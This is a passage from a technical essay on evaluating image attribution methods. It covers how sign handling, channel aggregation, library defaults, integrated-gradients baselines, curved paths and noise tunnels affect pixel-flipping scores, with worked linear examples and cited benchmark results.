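Suppose that a flip adds noise with a mean of zero, so the pixel is as likely to get brighter as darker. The average change in a linear logit is then zero for every pixel, and all rankings tie. The probability behaves differently. In a two-class model it is

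$$p(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the linear logit of the class against the alternative. Above $p = ½$ this curve flattens out, so a rise in the logit adds less to the probability than an equal fall takes away. Noise that leaves the logit unchanged on average therefore lowers the average probability.

The size of the effect follows from the curvature. Let $K$ be the set of flipped pixels and let each receive independent noise with variance $s^2$. The noise in the logit then has variance $s^2 \sum_{i \in K} w_i^2$. A second-order Taylor expansion around the original logit gives

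$$\mathbb{E}[p] \approx p - \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)(2p-1)\, s^2 \sum_{i \in K} w_i^2$$

For $p$ above one half, the drop grows with the sum of the squared weights, so the best order starts with the largest $w_i^2$, or equivalently the largest $|w_i|$. A negative weight is as useful as a positive one of the same size because the noise moves the pixel both up and down.

The expansion is accurate only for small noise, but the ranking is right for Gaussian noise of any size. The probability curve bends downwards above a logit of zero and upwards by the same amount at the same distance below it. A bell curve centred above zero puts more weight on the part that bends downwards, so widening it always lowers the average probability. If the probability starts below one half, noise raises it on average, and the absolute gradient becomes the worst ranking for deletion.

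The four-pixel model allows an exact check. Its logit of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.646. If a flip adds 1 or −1 to a pixel with equal chance, flipping pixel 1 moves the logit to 3.6 or −2.4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.973 and 0.083, which average 0.528. The average is 0.564 for pixel 2, 0.617 for pixel 3 and 0.638 for pixel 4. The average logit is 0.6 in every case, but the average probability drops more for pixels with larger absolute weights, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 for pixels 1 to 4.

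This case is similar to ordinary pixel flipping. Replacing a pixel with the average colour of the training images darkens it if it was brighter than average and brightens it if it was darker. A map that contains only gradients can't be used to predict which will happen. If bright and dark pixels are equally common and unrelated to the weights, the replacement acts like zero-mean noise, and the sign of the gradient doesn't help predict whether the score will fall.

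The same is true of the sign of IG from black on a linear model. No pixel is darker than black, so the difference from the baseline is never negative and each attribution has the same sign as its weight. Signed IG was the best ranking in the four-pixel example because the test also moved every pixel towards the baseline. It loses that advantage when the test moves some pixels up and others down.

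If the sign is uninformative, and positive and negative weights are about equally common and equally large, a signed ranking should do no better than its reverse. Kavak and Wachinger replaced pixels with the average colour in both insertion and deletion, so the difference between the two results measures how much better a ranking does than its reverse. On ResNet-50, the absolute difference is at most 0.003 for the signed gradient and 0.008 for IG from black across all three sets of photographs. On the transformer PVT-v2-B2, it reaches 0.043 and 0.049 respectively, so the argument fits the convolutional network better.

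The two-class argument explains why gradient saliency can discard the sign with little loss in such a test, but it does not fully explain the gain. It predicts that the absolute gradient should beat the signed one on deletion as well, yet the absolute gradient lost there in five of six settings. The deletion curves on ResNet-50 also average between 0.09 and 0.20, so the probability must be below one half for much of the test, where the argument predicts the opposite effect. The two-class model can only be a partial account, because a classifier with 1,000 classes has many competing logits and neighbouring pixels in a photograph do not vary independently.

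### Where the sign gets lost in practice

Few researchers write these methods from scratch, so the treatment of sign often comes from a library's default settings. In Captum, the Saliency method returns the absolute value of the gradient unless the user sets `abs` to false. Its Integrated Gradients method has no such option and returns signed values. Anyone who runs both methods with default settings is comparing an unsigned map with a signed one, as Kavak and Wachinger did in their main comparison.

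IG has another switch, `multiply_by_inputs`, which is on by default. With it off, Captum doesn't multiply by the distance from the baseline and returns only the average gradient along the path. On a linear model that average is $w_i$, the same as the signed gradient. Turning the switch off therefore makes IG measure sensitivity instead of contribution, and the result no longer satisfies completeness.

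#### Colour channels

The order of operations matters when software combines a pixel's three channel values, because positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose pixel A has gradients of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and pixel B has 0.2 for all three.

| How the channels become one number | Pixel A | Pixel B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, then sum | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
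| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Sum, then absolute value | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |

All three could be called "absolute gradient" in a paper. By default, Captum takes the absolute value of each channel's gradient and leaves the user to combine the channels, so summing its output corresponds to the first row. To get the third row, a user has to request signed gradients, sum them across channels and then take the absolute value.

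The best row depends on the test, as it does for single values. If a flip darkens all three channels by the same amount, a linear logit changes in proportion to the sum of the gradients, so flipping pixel B changes it three times as much as flipping pixel A. If a flip instead adds independent zero-mean noise to each channel, the typical size of the change depends on the sum of the squared gradients, which is 0.42 for A and 0.12 for B.

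With signed IG, there is less choice in how to combine a pixel's channels. On a linear model, when the replacement value equals the attribution baseline, the pixel's total contribution is the signed sum of its channel attributions. If these are 0.6, −0.5 and 0, replacing the whole pixel lowers the score by 0.1. Summing the absolute values would give the pixel 1.1 and could move it to the top of the ranking.

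Xplique's *Saliency Maps* returns the largest absolute gradient among the channels, as in the second row of the table, while its *integrated gradients* averages the channels by default. Picard and colleagues used Xplique's default settings for their experiments on real networks. If those defaults match the current documentation, "Saliency" refers to the absolute gradient in those experiments but to the signed gradient in their propositions.

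#### The evaluation library

The software that runs the test can remove the signs from an attribution map even if they are right. Quantus has its own `abs` option for pixel flipping, which is off by default in the current documentation, so the metric ranks the map as given. Turning it on can change IG's ranking from the best possible to worse than chance, as in the four-pixel example.

The published examples do not follow that default. The sample code on the metric's documentation page turns `abs` on, although its map is an absolute gradient, for which the option makes no difference. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the library, also turns it on in its pixel-flipping example, without specifying an attribution method. A researcher who copies the example and applies it to IG gets an unsigned ranking instead of the signed ranking that the default produces.

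Another option, `normalise`, is on by default and scales each map by its maximum. This usually does not affect pixel flipping, because dividing all the values by the same positive number keeps their order. It can matter with `abs`, because Quantus normalises before taking absolute values. If the normalisation scales positive and negative values by different amounts, a pixel with a small negative attribution can rank above one with a larger positive attribution.

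Quantus' *Getting Started* cautions that normalisation and the choice between signed and unsigned maps can significantly affect results, and recommends varying the settings to which a metric is sensitive. By default, the library prints a warning whenever a user sets up a metric, and it includes a specific warning for taking absolute values when the metric's definition does not call for it. Users can switch these warnings off, and readers of the finished paper do not see them.

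The mismatch between the two methods appears in the same guide's sample code. The code uses Captum to compute absolute gradients and sums them over the channels, then computes IG from a baseline of zeros and sums it over the channels, keeping the signs. The sample images are handwritten digits with one channel, so values can't cancel across channels, but on colour photographs the same code would give gradient saliency the first treatment in the table and IG a plain signed sum. Quantus's ImageNet tutorial passes an `abs` flag to Captum's Saliency before summing the channels, so a method labelled "Saliency" in the results could be either the signed or the absolute gradient.

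#### Choosing the sign by its score

Some researchers tune how they treat the sign. *Hidden Monotonicity* used 50 validation images to choose the layer and the sign treatment for several of its methods, based on ranks in pixel flipping and in two tests of whether the map highlights the object, and then reported scores on 566 other images. Using separate images guards against fitting the choice to the test images, but the methods no longer share a sign treatment. The treatment can differ between networks even for the same method, as with occlusion, which the tables list with absolute values on VGG-16 and with signs on ResNet-18.

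*Hidden Monotonicity* turned off the absolute-value option in Quantus, but the IG maps had already lost their signs before Quantus received them. The IG results on both networks therefore use absolute values, and the Quantus setting alone does not identify the version of IG.

Those tables include deconvolution with both absolute and signed values on the same network and layer. Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network's activation functions. On ResNet-18, its pixel-flipping score over the first 20% of the image is 1.177 with absolute values and 1.203 with signs, where higher is better because the score measures the drop in the logit. Over the first 5%, absolute values score slightly higher, at 0.151 compared with 0.147. The gap is much larger on Selectivity, where lower is better, with scores of 5.474 for absolute values and 3.934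 for signed ones. The effect of the sign can thus be negligible in one test and large in another, though we can't infer much from deconvolution about how large it would be for IG.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* introduced FullGrad, which combines the gradient of the input with the gradients of the network's internal bias terms. The paper compared a version that takes absolute values with one that keeps the signs on handwritten digits, and found that the better choice depends on what the test rewards.

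In the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, a smaller change is better. Removing half of the pixels changed the output by 6% on average for the version with absolute values and by 19% for the signed version. Removing 70% changed it by 8% and 34%, respectively. This makes sense because a signed map ranks pixels with large negative attributions lowest, and removing those can change the output a great deal. In the four-pixel example, signed IG would remove pixel 2 first and change the score by 1.0, while absolute IG would remove pixel 1 first and change it by 0.3.

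In digit flipping, where the aim was to turn an 8 into a 3, the signed version did better, shifting the log-odds between the two digits by an average of 12.9, compared with 8.3 for the other version. Results varied widely between images, with a spread of about 20 for each version, so this gap is less convincing than the one for the lowest-ranked pixels. But its direction is expected, since the task requires separating evidence for one digit from evidence for the other.

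The paper recommends choosing the processing that suits the metric most relevant to the application. This is reasonable for someone who needs a useful map for a known purpose, but it causes trouble when the metric is used to decide between two methods, because one can benefit from a sign treatment that the other never received. To compare gradients with IG, a study would have to test both with the same set of sign and channel rules and report the score for each combination.

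## The zero baseline of integrated gradients

IG contains the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which gradient saliency lacks, so anyone who uses IG has to choose an attribution baseline $x'$. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observed in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that people commonly set it to all zeros.

### What colour zero is

Networks receive pixels on different scales, so a baseline of zeros is a different image in different projects.

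| Pixel scale | Black | White | Colour of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | Black |
| −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 | Mid-grey |
| Standard ImageNet normalisation | about −2 | about 2.4 | Average colour of the training images |
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 0 | White |

The third row uses the usual normalisation for networks trained on ImageNet. For the red channel, this subtracts 0.485 from a value between 0 and 1, then divides by 0.229. The red value of a black pixel becomes −2.12, and the average red of the training images becomes zero.

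By default, Captum uses a baseline of zeros and 50 points on the path. The function call doesn't specify how pixels are scaled, so the same line of code starts from black in one project and from the average colour in another. On Kavak and Wachinger's scale, the default would have been mid-grey, so they had to set the baseline to −1 to get black. *Captum*, the paper on the library, says users need to choose the baseline carefully and mentions black, white and their average as common options for images.

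Authors often treat "zero" and "black" as the same. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes its baseline as both a black image and a tensor of zeros. These descriptions agree only if zero means black where the baseline enters the calculation.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed what can go wrong. They trained a small network on MNIST digits with pixels from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits on a scale from −1 to 0. Both networks have the same weights. If $m$ is the shift in pixel values, a change in the first layer's bias from $b_1$ to

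$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

cancels it exactly, so the two networks give the same output for every digit. Their gradients are identical too. IG from zeros nevertheless produces different maps, because zero is black for one network and white for the other. Gradient×Input also changes, since multiplying by the pixel value amounts to measuring its distance from zero. IG from black gives the same map both times because black moves with the scale.

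Tan (2022) objected in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* that this comparison shifts the image but not the zero baseline. When Tan shifted the baseline by the same amount, the original map returned. By the IG formula, this remedy also works when the shift $m$ varies from pixel to pixel, provided that $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every image, because each point on the shifted path has the same gradient as its counterpart on the original path and $x - x'$ does not change. Tan reported that the remedy fails for such shifts, so some other difference between the two networks must have caused the failure.

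### Baseline blindness

If a pixel has the same value as the attribution baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and so is its attribution, however steep the gradient. Pixels close to the baseline value get little credit for the same reason. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is also 0, IG gives blood sugar no importance, although such a reading would be fatal.

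With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale. Kavak and Wachinger saw the same problem in photographs of ski masks. Coloured pixels can also lose part of their credit. A pure red pixel, for example, gets none for its green and blue channels, because their values are the same as in black. A white or grey baseline causes the same problem for pixels of that colour.

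This behaviour is consistent with IG's own standards. If the baseline stands for missing content, a pixel that equals it is already missing and should get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the inventors of IG accepted this. But with a black baseline, IG gives no credit to black pixels even when they are part of the object in a photograph.

The zero baseline puts IG at a disadvantage when a pixel-flipping test replaces pixels with something other than black. Black pixels get zero attribution, so a signed IG ranking places them below every pixel with a positive attribution, and an unsigned ranking places them last. If the replacement is the average colour, black pixels are among those the test changes most. Gradient saliency ranks a black pixel by its gradient, like any other pixel.

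### A test with a different reference

A linear model with three input pixels shows the effect on the score. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The weights are $w = (-3, 1, 0.5)$, the bias is $b = 0$, and the image is $x = (0, 0.9, 0.8)$, so the initial score is $w \cdot x + b = 1.3$. The test replaces each pixel's value with 0.5.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | IG from 0 | IG from 0.5 | Actual drop when the pixel goes to 0.5 |
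|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Pixel 1 is black and has a negative weight, so brightening it to 0.5 lowers the score by 1.5, more than flipping the other two pixels combined. IG from zero assigns it zero attribution and flips it last. The scores after each flip are 0.9, 0.75 and −0.75, for a sum of 0.9, where lower is better. Gradient saliency flips it first because its weight has the largest absolute value, which gives scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.75 and a sum of −1.55. IG from zero does worse than a random order, which would average −0.2.

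IG from 0.5 also gets −1.55, the lowest sum possible, because its attributions equal the actual drops. IG from zero correctly measures how the score differs from that of a black image, but the test measures the difference from a grey one. If the test replaces pixels with black instead, IG from zero has the best sum, 0.4, and the other two rankings both get 1.7.

Gradient saliency does better here partly by luck. Suppose pixel 1 is white instead of black, so the image is $(1, 0.9, 0.8)$ and the score starts at −1.7. Replacing pixel 1 with 0.5 now raises the score by 1.5, so pixel 1 should be replaced last. Both versions of IG replace it last and get a sum of −5.1. Gradient saliency ignores pixel values, which avoids baseline blindness but also means it can't distinguish the two images. It still replaces pixel 1 first and gets −1.55.

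On MNIST, the test suits a black baseline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* reports that when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, removing half of the pixels changed the output by an average of 29% for the plain gradient and 0% for IG. With 70% of the pixels removed, the changes were 52% and 0.4%, and with 90% removed they were 88% and 44%.

This test turns removed pixels black, so baseline blindness would explain the size of IG's lead. An unsigned IG map with a black baseline gives the black background zero attribution, so the test removes those pixels first, which doesn't change the image. About four fifths of the pixels in MNIST are black, so the test can remove 70% of the pixels in a typical digit image without altering it. It doesn't have to remove pixels from the digit until near 90%, where IG's score gets much worse. The near-perfect scores before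 that point provide very little information about the network.

### Noise instead of black

On photographs, the best evidence about the baseline comes from Kavak and Wachinger, who replaced the black baseline with an image of random noise and kept the straight path. They drew each noise value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and clipped it to the range −1 to 1. They also averaged IG over 16 such images. The scores below are means over the six settings.

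| Method | Starting image or reference | Where it takes gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | None | At the photograph | 0.2535 | 0.2443 |
| Gradient×Input | Mid-grey | At the photograph | 0.1989 | 0.2926 |
| IG | Black | One straight path | 0.2636 | 0.2769 |
| IG | One noise image | One straight path | 0.1269 | 0.3474 |
| IG | One noise image | 16 irregular paths | 0.0989 | 0.4174 |
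| IG | 16 noise images | 16 straight paths | 0.0901 | 0.4578 |

Replacing the black baseline with one noise image halves IG's mean deletion score, and averaging over 16 noise images lowers it further. Each change improves both the deletion and insertion scores in all six settings. With one noise image, IG's mean insertion score is about the same as gradient saliency's (0.3474 against 0.3457), and its deletion score is much better. On ResNet-50, though, gradient saliency still scores much better on insertion than IG with one noise image for pets and flowers.

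Part of this gain may come from a closer match between baseline and test. Kavak and Wachinger replaced pixels with the average colour so that the replacement would not match the black baseline of standard IG. On their scale, the ImageNet average is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue, which is roughly 0.9 from black but only 0.1 from zero, the centre of the noise. The test therefore avoids favouring black but may favour the noise instead. They do not separate this effect from the others, so what follows is an inference from their scores.

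A linear model gives a rough idea of how much a closer match could help. Assume that the weights average zero and are unrelated to the pixel values. Let $s$ be the typical distance of a pixel from the replacement value, and $\delta$ the typical distance of the attribution baseline from it, both as root mean squares. The correlation between IG's attributions and the actual drops in the score is then

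$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \delta^2}}$$

For ImageNet, $s$ is about 0.45. With a black baseline, $\delta$ is 0.90, which gives a correlation of 0.45. A single noise image has the right average, but most of its individual values are far from it, so $\delta$ is still 0.73 and the correlation rises only to 0.53. The average of 16 noise images is much closer to grey, so $\delta$ falls to 0.22 and the correlation rises to 0.90. For Gradient×Input, whose reference is exactly mid-grey, the correlation is 0.97.

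Matching can explain only part of the gain. Gradient×Input beats IG from black on deletion in all six settings and on insertion in four, even though it uses one gradient instead of 100. It also beats the signed gradient on both averages, and the two differ only in that Gradient×Input multiplies by the pixel value. Both results fit the matching explanation. But if matching explained the whole gain, Gradient×Input should have the best scores in the table, and a single noise image beats it on both scores in every setting, although the linear model predicts the opposite.

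The rest probably comes from averaging gradients. The Spectral IG paper supports this. It compares Gradient×Input with IG from zeros on nine combinations of dataset and network, and IG has the better insertion and deletion scores in all nine. If both methods work on the same pixel scale, they share a reference and differ only in where they take gradients. The last three rows of the table above also support it. Averaging 16 irregular paths from one noise image, on which different pixels change at different rates, achieves about three quarters of the deletion gain from using 16 images and almost two thirds of the insertion gain, even though the average baseline in that version is no closer to grey than before.

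IG with noise baselines also scored better on tests that replace no pixels. The highest-ranked pixel fell on the object in 71% of cases with a black baseline, 81% with one noise image and 85% with 16. A match with the replacement value cannot produce that gain, and Gradient×Input, which has the closest match, scored only 69%. These figures make it unlikely that the noise baseline merely exploits the deletion test, although a method can highlight the object without being faithful to the network.

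Testing IG from a plain grey or average-colour image on the same benchmark would settle the matter, but Kavak and Wachinger did not do this. Repeating the test with black as the replacement value would also be informative, since the black baseline should then benefit from matching the replacement value.

### Other baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a constant-colour baseline. One is the valid image farthest from the photograph, in which dark pixels become white and bright ones black. This removes baseline blindness, but the baseline contains the outline of the object, so it hardly represents missing content. A blurred copy of the photograph is closer to what people mean by missing information, but IG then gives more attribution to fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred.

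Random noise isn't biased towards any colour, but any single noise image will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem but doesn't quite remove it in Kavak and Wachinger's version, where the cut-off sets about 16% of the noise values to exactly −1, the value of black.

Kavak and Wachinger centre the noise in their Gaussian baseline on mid-grey, while Sturmfels and colleagues centre it on the photograph. On a linear model, averaging IG over noise centred on the photograph would give every pixel an attribution of zero, apart from the effect of cutting off invalid values, because each pixel is as likely to lie above its baseline as below it. Results for one version are therefore weak evidence about the other.

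#### Samples from the training data

Expected Gradients uses real images as baselines. It repeatedly draws a training image $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path, computes one gradient there, and averages the results:

$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Because the baselines vary, a pixel's attribution is forced to zero only if every sampled image matches the photograph at that pixel. The attributions still add up to a difference in score, now between the photograph's score and the average score over the training images. Averaging over baselines takes more samples to converge than ordinary IG.

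In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, Expected Gradients has a mean deletion score of 0.1744 and a mean insertion score of 0.3722, and it beats IG with a black baseline on both in all six settings. A match between the baseline and the test's colour may help here as well, because on a linear model Expected Gradients gives the same result as IG with the average training image as its baseline, and that image should be close to the average colour that the test uses. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) raises the concern that Expected Gradients often gives irrelevant background too much importance.

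Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs using Inception V4. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either a mean value or a blurred copy and recorded the logit. Baselines drawn from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test blurred the pixels, as expected if a baseline benefits from matching the replacement. Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether uniform noise would benefit in the same way if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, but they did not test this.

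#### Maximum entropy

Tan argued that most baselines look uninformative only to people, and that what matters is whether the network finds them uninformative. The proposed baseline is the image for which the network is least certain:

$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(p(x)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all classes are equally probable. Gradient ascent on $H$ can find an image that produces this maximum, and one such image per network can serve as the baseline for every photograph.

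Tan tested this baseline by replacing pixels with the same maximum-entropy image and measuring how much the prediction's entropy rose, so higher scores are better. Even with its own image as the replacement, the baseline outscored the alternatives in only some comparisons. On a fully connected MNIST network, it scored 0.321, against 0.272 for zeros and 0.250 for black. On a convolutional MNIST network, it scored 0.511, below zeros at 0.531, although a version restricted to a single shade scored 0.542. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.445, slightly below Gaussian noise at 0.451.

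On the fully connected network, the plain gradient scored 0.269. It beat IG from black, roughly tied with IG from zeros and lost to IG from the maximum-entropy image. Which method did better therefore depended on the baseline, as it did in Kavak and Wachinger's results.

The farthest-image baseline scored lowest on both MNIST networks and close to most of the other baselines on CIFAR-10. Tan attributes this to the information the baseline contains about the original image. In related work, Kavak and Wachinger used noise images that a generative model had matched to individual photographs as baselines. When they shuffled these baselines so that each photograph got another's noise, deletion scores improved in all 12 comparisons.

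### Choosing a baseline to fit the test

These results suggest that IG's score is easy to improve by using the test's replacement values for removed pixels as the baseline. On a linear model, this always gives the best possible ranking. One objection is that this is circular, because a good score may reflect the shared reference image more than anything about the network.

Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods on the deletion test with ResNet-50 changed considerably with the replacement value, and they warned that someone could choose a value to favour a particular method. Tan's test is open to this objection because the maximum-entropy image serves as both attribution baseline and replacement value. Tan argued that other replacements leave information behind, but that does not remove the advantage of using the same image for both.

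It is reasonable to match the baseline to the test's replacement value, because an IG map always explains the difference from some reference. For example, a radiologist might want to know how a diagnosis would change if a bright spot had the shade of healthy tissue. Both IG and the test should then use that shade instead of black. The circularity matters when researchers use the score to argue that a baseline is better in general, or that IG is better than gradient saliency, which has no baseline to adjust.

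Sturmfels and colleagues suggested comparing all baselines under every kind of pixel replacement that corresponds to one of them. This would make it easy to recognise a baseline that won only when the replacement matched it. Winning under unrelated replacements as well would be much stronger evidence for a baseline.

### Noise from flat stretches of the path

Noisy gradients along the path can remain a problem for IG even with a better baseline. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the network's output along the path from the baseline to the photograph, it rose quickly near the start and then flattened out. IG gives every part of the path equal weight, so if the rise takes up the first tenth, 90% of the gradients in the average come from the flat part. Gradient saliency takes its only gradient at the photograph, at the end of the same flat part.

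A flat output does not mean that the individual gradients are zero. At any point on a straight path, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Large positive and negative terms from different pixels can cancel and make this sum zero, but IG adds up each pixel's terms separately. In the following invented example, the values of three pixels each change by 1, and the output rises by 1 in the first tenth of the path.

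| Pixel | Gradient in the first tenth | Contribution | Average gradient afterwards | Contribution | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | | 0 | 1.0 |

The gradients after the first tenth of the path are small, but they accumulate over nine times the distance and reverse the order of the pixels. The attributions still add up to the change in score, so a completeness check would not reveal anything unusual.

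*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani et al., 2020) found this kind of imbalance in practice. Gradients from parts of the path where the output hardly changes had a disproportionate influence on the final attributions. In the paper's tests, a variant of IG that relies mainly on the steeper parts was more faithful and less sensitive to noise.

Some of the influence from flat stretches is legitimate. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, the later gradients are part of each pixel's true contribution, and every path between the same two images gives the same attributions. In a real network, though, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so a gradient from the middle of the path measures that pixel's effect in a half-darkened photograph, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

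### Paths that are not straight

Because the path matters only when pixels interact, several newer methods keep IG's formula but change the order in which pixels move from the baseline to the image. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, changed the least important pixels first instead of moving all pixels at the same rate. In their example, the map has less noise outside the object, a flower pot. In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, Guided IG improves the mean deletion score from 0.2636 to 0.2266 but worsens the insertion score from 0.2769 to 0.2613.

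Spectral IG brings in broad structure before fine detail. For each colour channel, it writes the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a sum of simple patterns, using singular value decomposition. The patterns with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$ account for most of the difference and usually show large shapes. Pattern $i$ begins to appear at the point

$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

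on the path and is complete at $s_i + \omega$. With the paper's setting of $\omega = 0.4$, the largest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4, one with half its singular value between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives back the straight path of ordinary IG. The idea is that fine texture, which can cause erratic gradients, stays out of the image until its main shapes are visible.

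Across three datasets and three networks, the difference between insertion and deletion scores averages 0.407 for Spectral IG and 0.288 for IG (higher is better). Spectral IG scores higher in all nine combinations of dataset and network, though by only 0.005 on flowers with VGG-16. It takes 1.21 seconds to compute a map, compared with 1.05 for IG.

Spectral IG still starts from zeros, and the paper lists the fixed baseline as a limitation. Its path can give credit to a pixel that equals the baseline, because the partial patterns may change the pixel's value before returning it to where it began. On a linear model, however, those changes cancel and the attribution is zero again. In the three-pixel example, Spectral IG from a black baseline would therefore rank the pixels as ordinary IG did and get the same poor score.

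Kavak and Wachinger's experiments with generative models are a reason for caution about curved paths. These models turn noise into a photograph in small steps, and running one backwards gives a noise baseline and a curved path from it to the photograph. When they replaced the curve with a straight line between the same two images, the mean deletion score improved from 0.1555 to 0.1367 for one model and barely changed for the other, from 0.1364 to 0.1370. Most of the advantage over standard IG came from replacing the black baseline. Kavak and Wachinger did not test Spectral IG, whose path needs no generative model, and the Spectral IG paper's main comparison leaves out gradient saliency.

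## Noise tunnels and what they do to each method

A noise tunnel varies the photograph, whereas random baselines vary only the image at the start of the integrated gradients (IG) path. The name comes from the Captum library, where `NoiseTunnel` wraps another attribution method. According to *Captum*, it works with most of the library's methods, so a user can put either gradients or IG inside it. The procedure has four steps.

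1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon_i$ for every input value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$.
2. Add these numbers to the photograph and compute the attribution map $A(x + \varepsilon)$ of the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this $n$ times with fresh noise.
4. Combine the $n$ attributions of each pixel into one number.

Captum offers three rules for the last step. SmoothGrad takes the mean $M_i$, the squared form takes the mean of the squares $Q_i$, and VarGrad takes the variance $V_i$:

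$$M_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_i\big(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big), \qquad Q_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_i\big(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big)^2, \qquad V_i = Q_i - M_i^2$$

Suppose one pixel's attributions across four noisy copies are 3, −1, 2 and 0, and another pixel's are 1 every time. Both have a mean of 1. The first has a mean square of 3.5 and a variance of 2.5, while the second has a mean square of 1 and a variance of 0. The squared form and VarGrad therefore give higher scores to pixels whose attribution fluctuates, and neither keeps the sign.

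### How much noise, and how many copies

The same standard deviation can produce faint or overwhelming noise, depending on the pixel scale. A standard deviation of 1 equals the full range from black to white when pixels run from 0 to 1, but only about 23% of that range in the red channel after the usual ImageNet normalisation.

*Playing the Network Backward* avoids the problem by stating the noise level as a share of the input range. It uses 50 copies and tries 10%, 15% and 20%. These correspond to standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale and roughly 0.44 to 0.87 on normalised ImageNet pixels.

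Each noisy copy needs its own attribution map, so 50 copies take 50 gradient evaluations with plain gradients but 5,000 with 100-step IG. Captum can spread this work over several GPUs. In a test of IG with 2,990 steps on one image, eight GPUs cut the running time by 64%.

### Why raw gradients are noisy

Averaging is useful only if the gradient contains something that should average out. To look for it, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, used a Fourier transform to separate coarse and fine patterns in attribution maps, and averaged the results over 1,000 images. Maps from gradient-based methods contained more fine-grained variation than maps from methods that only query the model, and this variation came from the gradient itself.

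Much of the noise in the gradient has been traced to max-pooling layers, which shrink their input by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to that value and the others get none, even if they were almost as large. This leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and a tiny change to the image can move the gradient to a neighbouring position by changing which value is largest. Average pooling instead divides the gradient evenly across the block.

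In ResNet-50, the fine-grained share of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. The same happened in an untrained copy of the network, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling changed the result substantially. Muzellec and colleagues examined striding, where a filter moves across the image several pixels at a time, as another source in VGG-16.

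The fine pattern seems to carry little information about the model. A gradient should predict how the output changes after a small change to the image. When Muzellec and colleagues removed the gradient's high frequencies, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise made the error much larger.

### What the mean does to a gradient

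The mean of the signed gradients over many noisy copies is itself a gradient, but of a different model. Let $f_s$ be the smoothed model, whose score for an image is the average score of its noisy copies. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \frac{\partial f_s(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

because averaging and differentiating can swap places. A standard identity for normal noise gives the same quantity without any gradients:

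$$\frac{\partial f_s(x)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\, f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that best fits the score against the noise in pixel $i$. Signed SmoothGrad therefore measures sensitivity over a distance of about $s$, whereas the raw gradient measures it over an infinitesimal distance. Pixel flipping usually changes a pixel by a sizeable amount, so the smoothed slope should better predict the effect of a flip.

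An invented score with two inputs shows how large the difference can be:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(100\,x_1) + 3x_2$$

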